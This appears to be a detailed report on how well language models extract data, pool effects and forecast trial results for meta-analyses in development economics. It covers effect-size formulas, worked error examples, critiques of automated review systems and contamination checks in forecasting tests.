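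Recent models have the same weakness. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors (2026)* compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with human reviewers on STROBE, a checklist for reporting observational studies. The models agreed completely with the reviewers on standard formatting items. But Gemini's agreement with the senior reviewer was worse than chance (−0.25, where zero is chance) on whether a study had dealt properly with people lost to follow-up. Households move away during long field trials, so policy reviewers have to judge this in almost every study.

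Field trials raise other problems for a model that has learned the conventions of drug trials. In a cash transfer trial, households know whether they received cash, and researchers often measure consumption by asking them. A model that applied the rules on blinding strictly would mark down nearly every such trial, which wouldn't help a reviewer tell the better ones from the worse. To judge selective reporting, a reviewer compares the paper with the analysis plan the researchers registered beforehand. A model that has only the paper can't do this, though it may still return a rating.

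It is safer to ask the model for the facts behind a rating, such as how many households dropped out of each group, with the sentence or table that gives them, and have a person make the judgement. In the April 2025 test, the models found 70% to 78% of such facts in medical trials, which tend to describe them in standard terms, unlike many economics papers.

Deriving the overall rating from the five area ratings takes little judgement. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic? (2026)* tests whether models rate consistently, partly by giving them the five ratings and asking for the overall one. Under RoB 2, a trial is at low risk overall only if all five areas are, and at high risk if any area is. Ordinary code can apply that rule. The exception is a trial with some concerns in several areas. Reviewers may treat it as high risk, and can set the threshold for doing so in the protocol.

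### What has changed with newer models

Newer models extract data more accurately, but the gain varies between tests. Switching the GPT-4o system to OpenAI's o3, with the same prompts, raised accuracy on five insomnia trials new to the system from 62% to 75%. Accuracy rose from 69% to 82% on text items and from 60% to 74% on numbers. In Cinar and colleagues' test, moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised accuracy by less than four percentage points.

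Romanov and colleagues tested more recent models in a study published in August 2026. They gave each model an expert's prompt and one paper at a time in the ordinary chat window, and ran every extraction five times. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The other four models averaged 86%. DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.2.

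The remaining errors were mostly about context. Overall, the seven models extracted the two measured values correctly about 99% of the time, but identified the type of protein preparation they came from correctly only 81% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper reports 93% to 97% for the measured values. The corresponding mistake in a field trial would be copying the effect correctly but recording the wrong arm or follow-up date.

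The models also returned many unrequested results. GPT-5.5 found 99.5% of the expected entries and added 2.7 others for each one. Claude Opus 4.7 found 95.4% and added 1.9 for each one. Someone has to sort through the extra entries, which reduces the time saved.

Answers still change between runs. Across the seven models, 76% of items were right in all five runs, 19% were right in some and wrong in others, and 4% were wrong every time. Repeating the extraction can expose the inconsistent items, but not the ones that are always wrong. Kimi K2.6 scored 95% in one run and between 78% and 80% in the other four, so a team that tested it once could have been badly misled. Romanov and colleagues recommend running the extraction at least five times and taking the majority answer.

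The prompt still matters. Accuracy fell for all seven models when each wrote its own prompt from simple instructions. The drop was about five percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 32.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not done the web searches it was told to do first.

A change of model partway through extraction can also disrupt a review, because the team will have data from two different methods. Lagisz and colleagues tested Elicit on seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. When they repeated the extraction from a second account, 90% of the answers were the same. After the company changed the underlying model, only 77% of the new answers matched the originals, and the supporting quotations matched in just 10% of cases.

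Improvements to the surrounding software have mostly made answers easier to check. *ReviewPilot (2026)*, a multi-agent system released in October, scored only 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher on F1 than a single prompt. But 70% to 71% of its answers were both completely correct and backed by a quotation that software could find in the paper, compared with 53% to 56% for the single prompt. A person still has to confirm that the quotation supports the answer, but can do so without reading the whole paper.

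In economics, the best documented recent example is *Optimal Inflation Rate*, which used Claude Opus 4.5 to extract 777 estimates. The team first adjusted its prompt until the model's answers matched 79 estimates from seven papers that a team member had coded by hand. They then checked every entry from 31 papers, mainly the oldest, longest and most complex, against the source. In a trial on four papers, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded too few features of the economic models and misclassified the policy regime, so the team paid about 5% more for Opus. Extraction cost about 30 cents and took less than five minutes per paper, compared with most of a working day for a person.

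These papers calculate the best inflation rate from theoretical models, and only 16 of the 777 estimates came with an ordinary standard error. Extracting them therefore hardly tested the step that causes trouble with field trials, which is matching each coefficient to its standard error, treatment arm and outcome across several tables. The Asian Development Bank's comparison did test extraction of numbers spread over several tables, but it used models from 2025.

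## Converting and pooling extracted results

After extracting the numbers from each trial, a team converts them to Hedges' g and averages the results. Ordinary code does this arithmetic the same way every time. The model's role is to identify what each number is. If it mislabels one, the formulas still produce an answer, so the error can go unnoticed. The conversion formulas below come from the handbook of the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research.

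### Hedges' g from means, coefficients and percentages

Suppose a trial gives farm training to 200 households and nothing to another 200. The trained households harvest 1,050 kg per hectare on average and the others 1,000 kg, and harvests in each group have an SD of 500 kg. The effect size is

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SDₚ

M₁ and M₂ are the mean outcomes of the programme group and the comparison group. SDₚ is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the SDs of the two groups (SD₁ and SD₂) according to their sizes (n₁ and n₂):

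SDₚ = √[((n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

J is the small-sample correction, 1 − 3 / (4 × (n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1). With 400 households it is 0.998, so g is 0.10. The standard error of g is

SE(g) = J × √[(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + g² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))]

which is also 0.10 here.

If the paper reports a regression, the treatment coefficient b replaces M₁ − M₂, and the standard error becomes

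SE(g) = J × √[(SE(b) / SDₚ)² + g² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))]

SE(b) is the coefficient's standard error, and SDₚ is still the outcome's SD before any controls. If the regression controls for last year's harvest and explains 40% of the variation, SE(b) falls from 50 kg to about 39 kg, and SE(g) falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

When the paper gives no SD, code can use the t-statistic (t = b / SE(b)) and R², the share of the variation that the controls explain:

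g = J × t × √[(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) × (1 − R²)]

In the example, t is 1.29 and g is again 0.10. Without the (1 − R²), g would be 0.13. The Clearinghouse also accepts the SD of the same measure before the programme, or the SD of one group. It doesn't accept "p < 0.05" as a basis for the calculation, because many effect sizes would fit it. So the significance stars that economists print beside coefficients can't replace a missing SD.

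Some papers report only the SD of households' changes in harvest. Changes usually vary less than harvests do, so dividing by this SD inflates the effect size. With a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and follow-up harvests, g would be 58% too large.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as school enrolment, the regression coefficient is often a risk difference, the gap between two percentages. The code adds it to the comparison group's share (p₂) to get the programme group's share (p₁), then calculates

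g = ln[(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂))] / 1.65

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of enrolment in the two groups. The standard error is

SE(g) = (1 / 1.65) × √[1/(n₁p₁) + 1/(n₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n₂p₂) + 1/(n₂(1 − p₂))]

A rise from 40% to 45% gives a g of 0.12, with a standard error of 0.12 if each group has 200 people. A five-point rise from 5% to 10% gives a g of 0.45. Another common method, dividing the risk difference by the SD of the yes-or-no outcome, gives 0.10 and 0.19 for the same two rises. Because the methods give different values, the protocol should name one for all the studies. The model has to extract the comparison group's percentage as well as the coefficient, because the effect size depends on both.

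### Correcting for clustering

If a trial assigned whole villages, the code has to enlarge the standard error by the square root of the design effect:

η = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the average number of people per village, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the outcome's variation that lies between villages. With 20 villages of 20 households and a ρ of 0.10, η is 2.9, and the standard error of g rises from 0.10 to 0.17, while g itself hardly changes. When a paper doesn't report ρ, the Clearinghouse assumes 0.20 for school achievement and 0.10 for other outcomes. These defaults come from education research, so a review of farming or health programmes may need different ones.

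The correction applies only if the reported standard error does not already account for clustering. A note under the table usually says whether it does, and the model has to record the answer. If the model misses a note saying that the standard error is already adjusted, the code will correct it a second time, to 0.29, and the trial will get about a third of the weight it should have.

When a paper analyses village or school averages, dividing by the SD of those averages overstates the effect size, because averages vary less than individuals do. In one of the Clearinghouse's worked examples, this would give an effect of 0.68, while the proper conversion gives 0.36.

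### Pooling five trials

Suppose a review finds five trials with 200 people in each arm, and their effects are 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.10. The farm training trial is the third. A random-effects model gives each trial a weight

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

where SEᵢ is the trial's standard error and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects between trials. The pooled effect is Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ, the sum of each effect times its weight divided by the sum of the weights, and its standard error is 1 / √Σwᵢ.

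To estimate τ², the code first measures how far the trials lie from their average:

Q = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² / SEᵢ²

where ḡ is the pooled effect calculated with τ² set to zero. If the trials differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of trials. The two measures of heterogeneity follow from the excess:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / C

C is a scaling factor, Σvᵢ − Σvᵢ² / Σvᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ². I² and τ² are set to zero if they come out negative. I² is the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain, while τ² is in squared SDs. This way of estimating τ² is the DerSimonian–Laird method. Many programs, including AutoSynthesis, instead use restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates τ² by repeated adjustment.

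In the example, Q is 2.5, less than the expected 4, so τ² and I² are both zero. The pooled effect is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.19. If the fifth trial had assigned treatment by village and the code had corrected for clustering, the pooled effect would be 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18), and the interval would include zero.

The formulas also assume that the estimates are independent. If each of the five trials reported results for two crops and the code treated these as ten separate trials with the same effects, the interval would shrink to between 0.04 and 0.16, even though the number of households studied was the same. A team can avoid this by first averaging the estimates within each trial, or by using a model that accounts for the correlation between them.

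### What one wrong entry does

| Mistake | Effect recorded | Pooled effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | 0% |
| Third trial: standard error of the mean read as the SD | 1.41 instead of 0.10 | 0.36 (−0.12 to 0.85) | 97% |
| Third trial: SD read as the standard error of the mean | 0.01 instead of 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) | 0% |
| Fifth trial: sign reversed | −0.20 instead of 0.20 | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) | 45% |

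The first mistake, reading a standard error as an SD, is easy to make because many tables print a standard error under each group's mean. With 200 households per group, the standard error of the mean is the SD divided by √200, or 35.4 kg instead of 500 kg. Dividing the 50 kg difference by 35.4 gives 1.41. Cochrane calls this mistake "a particularly misleading error". In a regression table, using the coefficient's standard error as the SD makes the calculated g equal to the t-statistic, which is 1.00 for this trial if the regression has no controls.

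This mistake is easy to notice in the results. An effect of 1.41 SD is twenty times the average in the World Bank's database, and I² jumps to 97%. The interval also widens to include zero, so a single inflated effect removes the review's evidence that the programme works. The error is larger in larger trials because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. With 50 households per arm, the recorded effect would be 0.71, which is easier to overlook.

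The reverse mistake is much harder to spot. Cochrane's *Analysing continuous data* gives the usual conversion from a standard error to an SD, which is to multiply by √n. If the model labels the 500 kg SD as a standard error, the code multiplies it by 14 and the trial's effect shrinks almost to zero. Null results are common, so the entry looks ordinary, but the pooled interval now includes zero.

A reversed sign is just as hard to see. It lowers the pooled effect from 0.10 to 0.02, and a ministry would probably conclude that the programme doesn't work. An I² of 45% would not stand out, since it was 76% in the human meta-analysis on persuasion. This mistake is easy to make with outcomes for which a lower number is better, such as dropout, and Cochrane requires reviewers to align the scales before pooling and to report any reversal.

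Software that searches the paper for each extracted number would accept all three entries. The team can catch the first two by having the code calculate g a second way. If the farm trial also reports a t-statistic of 1.0 for the unadjusted difference, the code would get a g of 0.10, which matches neither 1.41 nor 0.01. To catch sign errors, the model can record in a separate field whether the paper describes the result as an improvement, and the code can compare this with the sign of g. A person can also start by checking the trials that affect the average most. In the last row of the table, dropping the fifth trial raises the pooled effect from 0.02 to 0.08, while dropping any other trial moves it by 0.03 or less.

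### Keeping the model out of the arithmetic

The model has to read the paper to determine which groups a number compares, whether the number in brackets is a standard error, whether the analysis adjusted for clustering, and which direction of change is an improvement. Code should do the conversions, choose between the formulas according to which fields have values, and calculate the pooled effect and heterogeneity.

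Code must also write its results directly into the review. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical reviews that divides the work this way. In one version with fewer constraints, the model called a calculator eight times to help rate how certain the evidence was. The calculator was right every time, but the model replaced four of its results with wrong ones when it wrote the final answer. These results were ratings, not effect sizes, but a model could make the same error when copying a pooled estimate into a report.

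In Xie and colleagues' system, code normally applies rules to turn the model's answers about a trial into a risk-of-bias rating. When the model applied the rules itself, the share of high-risk judgements that it identified fell from 69% to 15%.

### AutoSynthesis and the human meta-analysis

AutoSynthesis follows this division and uses GPT-5.4 mini. Taherinezhad and colleagues first tried a single agent and a commercial product, Claude Science, but neither reliably completed the whole process. They report detailed results only for the example on the persuasiveness of messages written by language models. Two of the five authors had also written the human meta-analysis they used as the benchmark.

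The human team had included seven studies. AutoSynthesis included eight, five of them the same. It missed one study because its search didn't find the paper and another because it couldn't get the PDF. Of its three extra studies, one appeared after the human team's search and one was on a site the team hadn't searched. The third was a mistake, since it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

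After allowing for these reasons, Taherinezhad and colleagues credit the system with six of the seven studies and count seven of its eight as relevant. This is fair on the extra studies but generous on the missing ones, since neither missing study contributed to the average. Many more studies were lost later, when AutoSynthesis could extract and convert statistics from only eight of the 19 papers it had judged eligible. Human reviewers can sometimes recover such papers by writing to the authors.

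| | Human team | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as "close agreement with manual evidence synthesis". They point out that the two intervals overlap, that the difference of 0.12 is within a tolerance of ±0.20, and that the effects recorded for individual studies correlate.

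The intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093, about a fifth of the AutoSynthesis interval, and neither contains the other's estimate. Overlap is also the wrong test, because the two analyses share most of their studies and participants. Two teams that entered the same numbers from the same studies would get the same estimate, however wide the interval.

Only seven effects could be matched between the two analyses. They correlate at 0.69 (p = 0.085), and with so few pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95. Correlation also ignores constant differences. If AutoSynthesis had recorded every effect 0.12 too high, the correlation would have been perfect, but the pooled estimate would have been 0.12 too high.

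Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the search and unavailable papers rather than the statistics. These probably explain part of it, because the average depends heavily on which studies are included. In their breakdown, estimates on general persuasion average 0.331, while those on health average about zero. But the search doesn't explain why the matched effects differ, or why AutoSynthesis took 20 estimates from eight studies when people took 12 from seven. The wrongly included study is also unlikely to be the main cause, since dropping any one entry leaves the average between about 0.13 and 0.16. Pooling only the seven matched effects, once with each team's numbers, would show how much of the gap comes from extraction rather than study selection.

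### How close is close enough

The ±0.20 tolerance comes from Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. Their project gave the data from 100 published studies to 457 analysts, who each tested a study's main claim in their own way. The team decided in advance to count two results as the same if they were within ±0.05 SD of each other, and 34% of the reanalyses matched the original by that standard. They then tried ±0.20 to see how much the choice of tolerance mattered, and 57% matched. AutoSynthesis's estimate differed from the human estimate by about two and a half times the original ±0.05 tolerance.

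The studies that Aczel and colleagues used also had much larger effects than most policy trials, with a median of 0.43 SD. At the World Bank's average of 0.07 SD, a tolerance of ±0.20 accepts anything from −0.13 to 0.27. Software that answered zero to every question would pass for most policy programmes. In the five-trial example, the tolerance would catch only the mistake that everyone would notice anyway. It would miss the reversed sign, which changes the estimate by 0.08, and the SD read as a standard error.

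Even a tolerance of ±0.05 is wide for policy work, since it would treat effects of 0.02 and 0.07 as the same. The problem with a stricter tolerance is that human teams also disagree. Two teams pooling the same literature would make different choices about outcomes and specifications, and nobody has measured how far apart their results would be on the persuasion question. The fairest test would be to have a second human team repeat the benchmark and see whether AutoSynthesis's results are further from the first team's than the second team's are.

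A review team without the resources for that could base its tolerance on the decision the review will inform. If a ministry would fund a programme with an effect of at least 0.05 SD, the team can check whether the automated and human estimates fall on the same side of 0.05, and how often they do over several reviews. The two estimates for persuasion fall on opposite sides. Aczel and colleagues similarly checked whether each analyst reached the original conclusion, and 74% did. AutoSynthesis would not have, since it found a clear effect where the human team found none.

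Taherinezhad and colleagues see the system as a support for experts and think it is most promising for adding new studies to a meta-analysis whose methods people have already worked out. A team doing this could first run the system on the old studies and compare its results with the existing ones entry by entry.

### Other systems that run the whole process

Xie and colleagues compared MetaRigor with three other systems on seven medical reviews. Every system started from the same set of included studies, so the test left out searching and screening. MetaRigor correctly reported 72% of the 2,133 facts in the reference standard, and 83% of what it reported was right. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, reported 61% of the facts, and meta-pipe, an open system built for meta-analysis, reported 38%. Xie and colleagues built both the winning system and the test. The scores count facts, so they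 don't measure how far the pooled estimates were off.

They also traced individual errors through to the final reports. In a stroke trial, the outcome needed for the review was death within 90 days, which occurred in 68 of 177 treated patients and 71 of 171 controls. OpenHands, another general agent, extracted deaths in hospital instead, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174, and reported them as deaths within 90 days. Converted to g, the two results are −0.08 and −0.06, so the pooled effect would hardly change. But a reader would think that 24% of treated patients had died within 90 days, when 38% had.

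For another stroke trial, meta-pipe recorded 58 patients as having died or needed constant care, when the correct number was 36, and the wrong count went into the statistics and the draft. For one outcome, Codex found only one of six studies, which was too few to pool.

Replacing the model can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Xie and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra in MetaRigor, the share of extracted results that were right rose from 85% to 93%, but the share of results MetaRigor found fell from 87% to 69%. A meta-analysis with fewer wrong numbers but more missing trials is not necessarily more accurate.

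Their review of competing systems found that Manalyzer, released in 2025, has no standard procedure for pooling effects in its default settings, and that meta-pipe's developers reported no formal validation. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built from 422 meta-analyses published in Nature Portfolio journals, tests whether systems end up including the right studies. One system that used keyword search included an average of 45% of the studies in the published reviews across 86 test cases.

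The strongest claims concern otto-SR, which *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) first described as an end-to-end system. Cao and colleagues reported that it had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimated as about 12 work-years of work. At the 881 to 1,312 hours per review found in earlier simulations, the total would be between six and nine work-years. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both long since superseded. Sceptics urged caution, according to the headline of a Nature news story quoted in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025).

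A later abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* makes a narrower claim. It describes otto-SR as automating screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, and says two people verified the system's output before the meta-analyses. The 12 reviews are therefore evidence about otto-SR with human checking, like the medical reviews in which people checked Claude's extraction, and don't show what the pooled estimates would have been without the checks.

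Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies across the 12 reviews, compared with 64 in the originals, and wrongly excluded none in at least half of the reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer, since the system updated the reviews as well as repeating them. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. These switches are a poor measure of how far the estimates moved, because a small change can push an interval across zero, as the clustering correction did for one trial out of five. To judge such a system, readers need the old and new estimates side by side, with the list of studies behind each.

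## Predicting a study's results from its plan

Unlike the steps described so far, forecasting needs only a study's plan, so it can be done before the results are public. Economists who run trials often register them in a public database, with a description of the programme, the participants and the outcomes. Some also post a pre-analysis plan, which fixes the comparisons and regressions in advance. A language model can read either the registration or the plan and predict the effect on each outcome, with a range around each prediction.

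### Why a ministry would want a forecast

Policymakers often rely on expert forecasts when choosing between options, according to BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results*. A ministry that has to decide this year whether to extend a job-search service may find no trial of anything similar and have no time to run one. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, argues that a forecast is useful in this situation if it is more accurate than the guess officials would otherwise make. This standard doesn't settle whether a review should include the forecast alongside real trials.

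Some trials are completed but their results are hard to find. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) followed up 5,057 hypotheses that economists registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% had public results. Contacting the researchers directly raised the share by about six percentage points.

A forecast can also help a team choose which programmes to test and how many people to recruit.

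### How Vivalt tested the models

Vivalt took plans from the American Economic Association's trial registry and from the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers in many fields post study materials. Vivalt required that the results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Of 100 candidate studies, 39 had sufficiently detailed plans and no sign of earlier results. All but two of the 39 were randomised. They include trials of AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, a savings programme in Kenya and training to reduce food waste in Peru, and survey experiments on topics such as antitrust policy.

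Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions from the study plans, and GPT-6 Astra checked the drafts for gaps, duplicates and unclear units. Neither model received the finished papers. Each question specifies an intervention, an outcome, a group of people and a unit. For example, one question is how much eight pooled versions of an online shop's pricing scheme would change the probability that a visitor buys something, in percentage points.

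A separate step extracted the results from the papers and matched each question to at most one result. Most questions were eliminated during the process.

| Step | Questions left | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written from the plans | 14,103 | 39 |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 | 39 |
| Result convertible to SDs | 3,171 | 39 |
| Results that aren't treatment effects removed | 3,068 | 39 |
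| Poor matches and 60 complex interactions removed | 1,459 | 36 |

The forecasting models received the plan and the questions, with no web access or other tools. They gave an average forecast and several percentiles, in the outcome's own units where possible, and Vivalt converted these to standard deviations. The prompt instructed the models to allow for chance variation in a trial's result as well as uncertainty about the true effect.

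A model may return a forecast of five percentage points as either 5 or 0.05. Vivalt checked each forecast against the requested unit and the model's explanation, without looking at the study's result, and corrected it only where the intended unit was clear. A policy team should do the same check before using any forecast.

### Scores and benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra was the newest of the six models. Its training data ended in April 2026, so Vivalt scored it only on the 862 questions from 21 papers whose results appeared from May onwards. Its forecasts differed from the reported effects by a median of 0.053 SD and a mean of 0.098 SD.

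The paper's main score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared misses, which gives large misses far more weight than small ones. If three forecasts miss by 0.05 SD and a fourth by 0.40 SD, the median miss is 0.05 SD but the MSE is 0.042, and the fourth forecast accounts for 96% of it. Vivalt averages the squared misses within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with 300 questions counts no more than a paper with one.

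An MSE is hard to interpret without a benchmark. One benchmark forecasts zero for every question, and another forecasts the average effect in all the other papers. The table gives the scores on the papers released since May.

| Forecast | Training data end | MSE | MSE without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
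| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Mean of the other papers | | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column allows for the fact that the trial results are themselves estimates. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported effect by the trial's own sampling error. Vivalt therefore subtracts the squared standard error from each squared miss, for the 538 questions where one was available:

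adjusted MSE = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²]

GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error (MSE) is a little over half that of always forecasting zero. The square root of the MSE, which is easier to interpret because it is in SDs, is 0.15 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.20 for always forecasting zero, a reduction of about a quarter. With only 21 papers, the differences among the five newer models are too small to rank them.

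Neither benchmark is hard to beat. The mean of the other papers averages effects on unrelated things, such as patent drafting and admission to nursing homes, whereas someone advising a ministry would look for earlier trials of the same kind of programme. Vivalt approximated this with an older collection of 635 impact evaluations covering 20 types of development programme. For each pairing of a programme with an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt left out one paper, pooled the rest in a random-effects meta-analysis and used the pooled effect to predict the omitted paper's result. The median absolute error was 0.093 SD.

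Effects in the older collection are larger, which makes them harder to predict. After Vivalt scaled those effects down to match the papers released since May, the meta-analyses had an MSE of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the two sets contain different studies. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would beat a good meta-analysis of the programme a ministry is considering.

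### Ranges and repeat runs

The range between a model's 10th and 90th percentiles should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. It did so 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, which is consistent with the target, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. The models also tended to give wider ranges on questions where they made larger errors, so a team can treat a wide range as a warning.

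These ranges describe the estimate that a trial would report, including sampling noise. A ministry planning a national programme wants the true effect, so the ranges are wider than it needs. A team choosing what to pilot might rank programmes by the top of the range, to catch those with a chance of a large effect. Compared with ranking by the average forecast, this would change between 21% and 40% of the choices in the top tenth, but some programmes would move up only because their planned trials are small.

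When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 SD and GPT-5.1's by 0.040 SD. Two rewritten prompts, one asking for comparable studies and the other for several scenarios, did not consistently improve the forecasts.

### Small effects and influential papers

An error of 0.053 SD is small compared with the effects of many laboratory experiments, but not compared with the World Bank's average of 0.07 SD for development programmes. Suppose a ministry would fund a programme with an effect of at least 0.05 SD, and the forecast is 0.07. If the forecast misses by the median amount, the trial result would be about 0.12 or 0.02, and only the first would meet the ministry's threshold. A well-calibrated 80% range around such a forecast will usually include zero.

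The effects in Vivalt's sample were mostly larger than this. The error of a zero forecast equals the effect itself, so the benchmark's MSE of 0.040 is the average squared effect, which corresponds to an effect of 0.20 SD. For a programme whose effect is 0.07 SD, a forecast of zero has a squared error of only 0.005, a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's average. The models' errors are probably smaller on such programmes too, but the overall scores don't show whether the models still beat a forecast of zero there.

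A few large effects can also inflate the models' advantage over always forecasting zero. Adding the four papers released in January to the 32 released from February onwards raises the MSE of the zero forecast from 0.054 to 0.086, while GPT-5.5's MSE barely changes, from 0.033 to 0.032. The four January papers have an average squared effect of about 0.34, equivalent to an effect of roughly 0.58 SD, and one of them reports "massive learning gains" from supervised educational software in India. The models forecast these papers fairly well, but their advantage over the zero forecast is much smaller without them.

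A few papers also account for much of the models' error. When one paper at a time is dropped, GPT-6 Astra's MSE ranges from 0.018 to 0.022, so a single paper contributes about a fifth of the total. Vivalt's largest sample has 36 papers, so one surprising trial can noticeably change the average.

The test is smaller than it looks, because 594 of the 862 questions from May onwards come from two studies, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on admissions to US nursing homes. Giving papers equal weight stops these two from dominating the MSE. If each question has equal weight instead, GPT-6 Astra's MSE is 0.016, compared with about 0.025 for both benchmarks.

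### The questions that dropped out

Only a tenth of the original questions received a score. Many of the others had no clear counterpart in the paper, which is unsurprising when models write an average of 360 questions per plan, including questions about subgroups and several follow-up dates. The later screen matters more. Half of the 3,068 questions with a usable result failed it because the paper had answered a substantively different question or the match was too loose.

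This screen is necessary because a forecast of enrolment can't be meaningfully scored against a result on attendance, and the reviewers who applied it didn't see the forecasts. But it selects studies that went according to plan. Researchers change an outcome or a sample when the programme starts late, too few people take it up, or a survey fails, and these may also be the trials with unexpected results. The scores therefore apply to trials that report what they promised, and the error on other trials is unknown. However, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little sign that the missing results in economics are mainly null, and 64% of the results they could find were null.

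Detailed plans may also be easier to forecast. Forecasts tended to have smaller errors for studies with longer descriptions, although the pattern varied between models and sources, and studies with long plans may differ from the others in other ways. A ministry with a two-line idea has less detail to offer than any study in the test, so before asking for a forecast it should at least write down who will receive the programme, what they will get, and how and when the outcome will be measured.

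Another difference from ordinary use is that models wrote the questions, in a precise, standard form that officials might not use. GPT-6 Astra also reviewed questions for papers released between January and April, before its own training data ended, so it could have been trained on some of those results. The questions contain no results, and any help this gave would be slight, but only the papers from May onwards are unaffected.

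### Results the models may have seen

Data contamination, the presence of a study's results in a model's training text, is the main threat to any test of the model's forecasting. It can't affect a forecast for an unfinished trial, because there is no result to reproduce, but it inflates the model's measured accuracy on past studies, which a team uses to decide how much to trust that forecast.

The basic defence is to use only results released after a model's cut-off date, the point at which its training data end. Suppliers report these dates themselves. Anthropic gives two for Claude Opus 4.6, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 and a training data cut-off of August 2025. Vivalt counted only results released after the later date.

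A paper's release date isn't enough, because economists talk about their findings long before they publish. Vivalt screened for this in three stages:

1. The search for studies kept only papers that first appeared after the models' cut-off dates.
2. A second search looked for individual results in companion papers, conference programmes, seminar abstracts, authors' websites and CVs, and news coverage. If it found one result from a paper, Vivalt dropped the whole paper.
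3. During forecasting, the prompt asked each model to flag any result it recalled.

The second stage caught several papers whose findings were already public. Seminar abstracts had disclosed findings on video games and on support for unions, and presentation slides had disclosed a finding on green subsidies. Results from one arm of a trial of mentoring for childbirth staff had already appeared in another paper. In the third stage, the models flagged nothing for the 39 remaining papers. They did flag results for some papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so this check can detect at least some contamination.

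The training data could still have included a result from a source nobody found, and the model may be unable to identify it as a result. Researchers can also revise a plan after seeing their data. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, dates from May 2026, and Vivalt removed figures from it on how much pupils had used the tutor. Five plans included pilot findings, and the one for the nursing-home study gave racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. Pilot findings make prediction easier, though a policy team would also use them if it had them. Vivalt recalculated the scores without the papers whose plans had contained pilot findings, made-up example results or figures that had to be removed. On the 16 remaining papers from May onwards, GPT-6 Astra's MSE was 0.025, compared with 0.049 for always predicting zero.

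The older models provide the strongest evidence that contamination doesn't explain the scores. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, about twenty months before the papers released since May, and it still beat both benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, with data up to August 2025, did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra. If leaked results had driven the scores, the models with the latest data should have been clearly ahead. Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, where a leak would most likely show up. The models still beat the mean of the other papers, even though this removed nearly half the sample.

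Testing on trials that have no results yet would avoid most of the problem. The Agency Fund's *Forecast the results of social science RCTs* announces such a contest, organised with 3ie and several universities. It is due to open in December 2026. Entrants will forecast the results of unfinished trials from their pre-analysis plans by March 2027, and the organisers will drop any study that shares its results before then. They expect to name the winners in January 2028.

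### Simulated survey respondents

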